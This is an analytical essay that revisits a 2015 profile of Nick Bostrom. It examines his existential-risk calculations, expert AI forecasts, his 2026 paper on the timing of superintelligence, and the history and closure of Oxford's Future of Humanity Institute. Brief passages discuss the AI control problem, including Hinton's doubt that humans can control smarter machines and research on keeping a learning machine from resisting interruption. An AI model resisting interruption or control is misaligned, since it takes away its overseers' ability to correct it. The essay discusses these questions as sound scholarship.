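The source is Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", which assumes a far larger future. Bostrom estimates that software minds spread through space could live 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. With the same two small numbers, this gives 10³⁰ lives. But Bostrom printed the answer that Khatchadourian repeats, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Khatchadourian added a second error by replacing 10⁵² with "trillions", perhaps to make the number easier to read.

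| Figures | Future lives | Chance of that future | Cut in risk | Correct product | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian | 10¹² | 10⁻² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Bostrom, software minds | 10⁵² | 10⁻² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Bostrom, people on Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |

Neither mistake weakens Bostrom's argument much, because he makes the same point counting only people on Earth. If a billion people live at a time for a billion years, that comes to about 10¹⁶ lives, and cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives.

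Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind are inflated. One of his objections is that humanity must also survive every later danger to have such a long future. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last about a hundred centuries, which makes 10¹¹ lives. The same small cut in this century's risk is then worth about a thousand lives instead of a hundred million. The larger figure holds only if the risk falls almost to zero once the present dangers are past. That may happen, for instance if people settle many planets, but it is a guess about the future.

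Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge prize can also justify almost anything. Bostrom knows this well, having written a dialogue about it in which a mugger from another dimension gets Pascal's wallet by promising an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Khatchadourian cites the dialogue as an example of Bostrom's cleverness but doesn't explain how the mugger gets the wallet. Khatchadourian concludes that Bostrom "believes that his work could dwarf the moral importance of anything else". That would follow if Bostrom let such calculations decide what to do, but on his website he rejects the idea that he is "a consequentialist fanatic" who would favour any policy said to reduce existential risk.

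### The critics, and Stuart Russell's reply

Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early, as AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had publicly dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". He was milder in conversation, and accepted that the field must one day face these questions, on which he had written a brief paper decades earlier. Much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about timing. He said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years.

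Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook and one of Bostrom's firmest supporters in the field, answered with a story about physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be proved wrong within a day, but not that Etzioni was wrong. Russell also said that, as far as he knew, no one had proved that the problems Bostrom described weren't real. This is a better reply to Feigenbaum, who had objected to the date but not to the argument.

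In a more recent case that Khatchadourian cites, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted in October 2014 that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a network that did so. Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network was merely associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. Etzioni and Feigenbaum were also wrong about timing. By 2025, when Etzioni's ten years ended, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that could write, program and converse on almost any subject.

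Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer on technology, rejected the debate altogether. He thought it was "really about religion", with people turning to an end-of-days story to cope with being human. Bostrom gave this view some support on the walk through St James's Park, when he compared the merging of digital minds to religious ideas of heaven. Lanier may be right about why some transhumanists found the story attractive, but that is little evidence for or against the story itself, and it hardly explains Russell's concern about superintelligence.

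### The forecasts

Khatchadourian relied partly on Bostrom's poll for the timing and gives its median date as 2050. Müller and Bostrom ran the poll in 2012 and 2013 and describe it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to four groups and asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption.

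| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

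The overall medians were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent. Khatchadourian's 2050 is therefore the median answer from the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. It may still be the better figure, because more than two-fifths of the replies came from people who had attended the conferences on general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised, and who were committed to building it. The other two groups were less involved, though only 55 of their members answered.

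AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the 50 per cent date later, at 2057, perhaps partly because it defined the machine more strictly. AI Impacts' 2023 survey received 2,778 replies, and Katja Grace and colleagues, who published the results, reported a median of 2047. Sandberg remarked that later surveys have typically found shorter and shorter timelines, which is true of the 2023 survey but not of the 2016 one.

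Individual researchers' estimates varied just as much. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, gave a 25 per cent chance of AI by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. At the Royal Society, Khatchadourian heard Geoffrey Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". Hinton said he was in the camp that was "hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether anyone could control such a machine, Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can, because of biology, but less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

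As of late 2026, the date of 2070 looks far too late, and Hinton has abandoned it. In 2023, the year he left Google, he estimated that such machines were roughly five to twenty years away. He has since warned publicly that people may not be able to control them, much as he told Khatchadourian in 2015.

### Whether "doomsday" fits

The article's page title on The New Yorker's website is "The Philosopher of Doomsday", and the label has lasted. Big Technology's podcast interview about Bostrom's cheerful later book is titled *AI's Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It'll All Be Totally Fine*.

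The label suits the argument of *Superintelligence* better than it suits Bostrom. At the Royal Society he told the researchers it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. In St James's Park he told Khatchadourian that he said more about the risks because there was more to say about them, and that describing the pitfalls might be more useful than planning how to furnish "the great palace a thousand years from now". He had already concluded in the 2003 paper that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk to people, since it could protect them from other dangers.

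In *Deep Utopia* (2024), published nine years after the article, Bostrom supposes that the control problem has been solved and machines can do everything better than people, and asks what would then give human life a point. Work, study and even bringing up children would no longer need human effort. He compares people in this situation to a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure.

By 2025 Bostrom also thought superintelligent machines were coming. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him telling the London Standard that "It's all happening now". The next year he argued against the pessimists about when to build superintelligence. Among them were Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026) replied in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that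 if nobody builds it everyone dies too, because some 170,000 people already die every day. He compared building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition.

His simplest model gives people now alive an average of forty more years without superintelligence. If it could keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

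(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only twenty years, the limit would drop to 33 per cent. The result concerns average life expectancy and does not mean that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable.

In the fuller models, waiting makes launching superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

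All this counts only people who already exist. Counting everyone who might ever live, as the 2013 sum does, reverses the advice. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by even a millionth of one percentage point. In his forum post of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he had also meant to analyse this wider view but left it out for length. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance".

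That did not satisfy Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematical statistician who had once written that *Superintelligence* might be the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His alarm is understandable, since a hurried reader will remember the 97 per cent figure and forget whose lives Bostrom left out.

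Bostrom denies that he has changed sides. He writes on his website that people who have read only parts of his work take him for a "gung-ho transhumanist" or for an enemy of AI, and that his views have always been more nuanced and tentative. The 2003 paper supports this. He also has not withdrawn the warning in *Superintelligence*. He complains beside the book's entry on the site that people could have used the years since 2014 to prepare, but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips".

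## The Future of Humanity Institute, from the 2015 visit to its closure

In 2015 FHI occupied part of Littlegate House, an office building in central Oxford. Khatchadourian mentions only the street, which winds through a thousand-year-old part of the city. Thornhill, who visited a year later, saw a bland modern block that could have housed a provincial law firm. Ough calls the building cramped and ugly. He reports that FHI's staff credited Jaan Tallinn, an occasional visitor, with the joke that having so few windows would make the office easier for humanity's descendants to simulate on their computers.

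Khatchadourian described the inside of the institute as "part physics lab, part college dorm room". Notation covered the whiteboards, and the posters included one of *Brave New World* and one of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. The two conference rooms were named after Soviet officers who had helped to prevent nuclear war. Vasili Arkhipov talked his captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis, and Stanislav Petrov correctly guessed in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a computer error. The Arkhipov Room also held boxes of light bulbs, lampshades and spare mugs.

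Bostrom usually stayed at the office until two in the morning and came back the next afternoon. To save time he drank his lunch, an "elixir" of vegetables, blueberries, turmeric, oat milk and whey powder made in a three-horsepower blender. He also played audiobooks at two or three times the normal speed and chewed nicotine gum because he had read that it might sharpen the mind. His office had fourteen lamps and a desk with only a computer on it.

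Other accounts support much of this, though not always from direct observation:

| Detail in the profile | Support elsewhere | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late hours | Ough | Apparently interviews with Bostrom and his staff |
| Blended lunches | Ough | Apparently the same interviews, with a slightly different recipe |
| Fourteen lamps | Thornhill, for the brightness only | His own visit |
| Petrov and Arkhipov rooms | Sandberg, Ough | Sandberg worked there, and Ough visited in 2015 |
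| Whiteboards | Sandberg, Ough | The same |
| Office shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism | Indirect | The two bodies ran a joint project on policy priorities |
| Discussion of famine and extinction | Indirect | FHI's later interest in food supplies after disasters |

The famine discussion in the Petrov Room was probably not staged for a visitor. Sandberg later joined the board of ALLFED, a non-profit that works on feeding people after the largest disasters, and its team visited FHI in October 2021 to discuss food crises such as one caused by a nuclear winter.

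Ough reports that Tanya Singh, who held several senior administrative posts at FHI over five years and was at times Bostrom's assistant, knocked on his office door only seven or eight times. When she went in, she found him thinking in almost perfect stillness. Toby Ord described a more sociable side to Khatchadourian, saying that Bostrom often visited his office at the end of the day to leave him with a problem for the night.

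### How the institute worked

The profile describes what people at FHI thought about but very little of how Bostrom organised them. He gave researchers no teaching duties and put less and less pressure on them to publish in the usual academic venues. He told Ough that he had wanted to pick jewels and build a setting that would let them "scintillate" with as few distractions as possible. Sandberg said that FHI held very few planning meetings and that most meetings were about ideas.

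Most FHI researchers had contracts of two or three years. Sandberg says that dismissing anyone at Oxford is almost impossible, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. It offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. He thinks the system selected people who loved the work over "careerists". In the forum discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that short contracts also kept out established academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one.

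The contracts also made FHI dependent on constant hiring. If an institute has forty people on three-year contracts and 30 per cent stay on, only twelve remain after three years unless it hires replacements. FHI's actual turnover was less regular, because Sandberg, Ord and a few others stayed to the end, but an institute staffed this way could not survive a long hiring ban.

FHI treated research topics much as it treated contracts. Its staff looked for a neglected question, showed that progress was possible, attracted other people to it and then moved on. In its early years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, but it largely wound down this work from about 2010 as AI and global catastrophes came to seem more important. It later handed a project on insurance to another Oxford institute. Its programme on AI governance, which studied how governments and companies should manage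 the technology, began in 2017 and became an independent organisation in 2021.

Khatchadourian mentions neither Stuart Armstrong nor Daniel Dewey, whom FHI hired in 2011 and 2012 to work on AI safety. Armstrong later wrote a paper with Laurent Orseau on a small, precise part of the control problem, how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to resist interruption. Khatchadourian also leaves out Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, whose work shows that FHI had room for disagreement with its director on his main subject. In 2019 Drexler proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services instead of the single powerful agent that *Superintelligence* focuses on.

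Khatchadourian's most important omission for the institute's later history is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran much of FHI's administration. He also helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. Khatchadourian mentions the centre but does not say that an FHI manager helped create it.

### Where the money came from

Khatchadourian names two benefactors, James Martin and Elon Musk. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, but FHI's first grant and its extensions came to only £1.3 million over several years. Sandberg gives these sums for the main sources:

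| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
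| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million, and their proportions roughly match the shares Sandberg gives for 2005 to 2016: 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. His percentages therefore seem to leave out the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, which would have lowered the Martin School's share to about half. They also seem to leave out European Union money for an early project on enhancement.

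The reinsurer Amlin was still funding part of FHI when Khatchadourian visited. Insurers tend to rely on the same few catastrophe models, so an error in one model could mislead many of them at once, and FHI was studying how serious that danger was. Khatchadourian compares Bostrom's interest in extinction to an insurance agent's interest in risk, apparently without knowing about Amlin's funding.

The figures for Musk's money differ because they describe different things. He pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants at many institutions. Khatchadourian reports that FHI was about to receive $1.5 million of Musk's money for a unit that would work on policy. Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million is the total FHI's researchers received in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, so it probably includes the $1.5 million and some smaller awards. 404 Media's report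 on the closure, *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, lists Musk and the Future of Life Institute as separate funders, which may count the same money twice. The list omits Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor.

Khatchadourian also writes that FHI was helping to evaluate the applications for Musk's grants. He doesn't ask how the institute kept that work separate from its own application. There is no sign of anything improper, but Bostrom was an obvious person to ask about this.

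### Growth, the freeze and the closure

Thornhill counted a dozen or so researchers at FHI in 2016. Just before the pandemic it had around forty staff, plus interns and visitors, and was squeezing in desks wherever they would fit. Funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that took its approach from effective altruism, had made this growth possible. Its 2018 grant was the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received at that point, and about three times as much as FHI had received from its main sources in its first decade.

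Much of that money was never spent. Sandberg says the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that the two sides occasionally negotiated exceptions. Several former staff told him that relations had already worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018.

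Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the university could not easily accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. FHI's staff believed that such delays led to deaths. They may have, depending on what governments would have done with the forecasts.

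FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, a request the university apparently resented. In August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned. He had created FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and communicated too little with his staff. He added that Bostrom had put his own research before relations with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

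Someone other than Cotton-Barratt let the letter reach the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Ough read the letter himself. The letter is valuable evidence because a senior colleague wrote it well before the closure, when he still hoped FHI would improve.

The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021. Singh resigned in June 2022, when the staff had returned to its 2017 size, and the faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. Later that year the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose planned donations had excited many people at FHI, lost his fortune in a fraud scandal that damaged effective altruism as a whole. The row over the 1996 email then kept Bostrom away from the institute for much of 2023.

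Senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to run FHI under Bostrom's intellectual direction. They also discussed joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough reports no proof. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

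### Who was to blame

In the closing notice on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation", and Singh called it "death by a thousand paper cuts". The best-known example of these administrative problems is a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, a former administrator, confirmed in the discussion of Sandberg's report that he had needed 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

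Oxford gave no reason for the closure in its statement. It said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and it acknowledged the institute's contribution to a new field. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and had denied that the closure was connected with the email, an account Oxford has not contradicted.

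Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years, thought the breakdown was "not one-sided". He guessed that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was the biggest cause of the closure. He also criticised FHI for praising administrators who worked absurd hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary. Flynn, who blamed Oxford for the closure, agreed about the overwork. He wrote that Singh really had worked days of twenty-one or twenty-two hours, and that such sacrifices had done terrible damage to people's health and families.

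Some of FHI's offences were trivial. Its staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024), Ough adds that FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These lapses would not justify closing a research institute, but they show why administrators might have grown tired of FHI.

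Sandberg's own list of failures supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other departments, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. These admissions are credible because he loved the institute and otherwise blames the faculty.

*Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, an anonymous 2023 forum post, claims that Bostrom had lost five to ten administrators in a decade through "persistent micromanagement". Nobody can check the number. One defender replied that he was the main reason for FHI's success but agreed that he had overstretched himself by letting it grow so large.

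Participants also argued over the Global Priorities Institute, a newer centre in the same faculty that had kept the university's support. Some saw it as proof that a competent manager could work with Oxford. Others replied that it did more conventional philosophy, and that FHI had managed well enough for its first ten years. The comparison suggests that the faculty had no general objection to work on humanity's future. But it doesn't show that a better manager could have saved FHI, because the faculty has never publicly explained what it required to lift the freeze.

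### What the research was worth

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". But FHI also produced forty journal papers in its first twenty months or so, with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg admits that some of the work served mainly to satisfy grants.

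One later paper deals directly with a difficulty that Khatchadourian raises. He points out that humans have survived for two hundred thousand years, which makes it hard to say what could wipe them out. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record in 2019 to set an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. If nature had a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone in any given year, the chance of surviving so long would be

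(1 − 1/20,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. The true natural risk is therefore almost certainly lower. The obvious objection is that only survivors can look back at such a record, and the three drew on FHI's earlier work on this kind of bias. Sandberg thinks the result makes a strong case that most of the danger now comes from people.

Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, lists more than a dozen ideas for which FHI deserves much of the credit. One is the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

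1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

even though each laboratory is usually right. Bostrom and his co-authors concluded that people in this position should give more weight to what the others think. The advice has a cost, since it would also restrain a lone dissenter who happened to be right.

Carla Cremer, another former research scholar, thinks much of FHI's work was poor and possibly harmful. She objects to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI and pandemics, because the same institutions and incentives can produce many dangers at once. Factory farming, for instance, profits a few companies but exposes everyone to the risk of new diseases. FHI usually answered that a small institute could do little about these underlying causes. Cremer's criticism fits much of its output, but the famine meeting did address the kind of chain from one crisis to another that she wanted people to study.

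Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risks at another think tank, was kinder, crediting Bostrom and FHI with backing up their fame with serious research. But he thought the image of a single machine taking over the world had become outdated, because AI seemed to be developing as many systems. Sandberg himself worried that his colleagues may have shared one picture of the future and needed more people to challenge it.

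### What a visitor could have seen in 2015

When Khatchadourian visited Oxford, the freeze and the quarrel with Timpson were still years away, and a dozen people could manage without much structure. But Ó hÉigeartaigh had already seen FHI incur "heavy costs for being uncooperative" and had tried to repair its relations with the faculty and the Martin School. Khatchadourian quotes no administrators, though one could have told him about these problems.

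Khatchadourian did notice Bostrom's stubbornness about the position of an office plant or the choice of a font, but he presents it as a harmless quirk. Sandberg confirms the trait, recalling a long-running dispute with Bostrom over exactly how far the edges of FHI's diamond logo should curve inwards. The stubbornness seems more serious in light of Cotton-Barratt's complaint about delegation, though arguing over a logo is much less serious than mismanaging an institute.

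Bostrom's view that superintelligent minds would make most philosophy obsolete was a clearer warning, since his institute depended on a faculty full of philosophers. Near the end of the profile, he is thinking about expansion, which Khatchadourian remarks will require hiring people. Khatchadourian presents this as a sign of success, which it was, but it also meant more work for an already struggling administration.

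By 2019, many of the staff had suggested some form of administrative trouble in a shared document about what might destroy FHI. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. In the 2023 forum debate, one participant, apparently Ó hÉigeartaigh, proposed appointing a co-director to run the institute with Bostrom, but the hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier.
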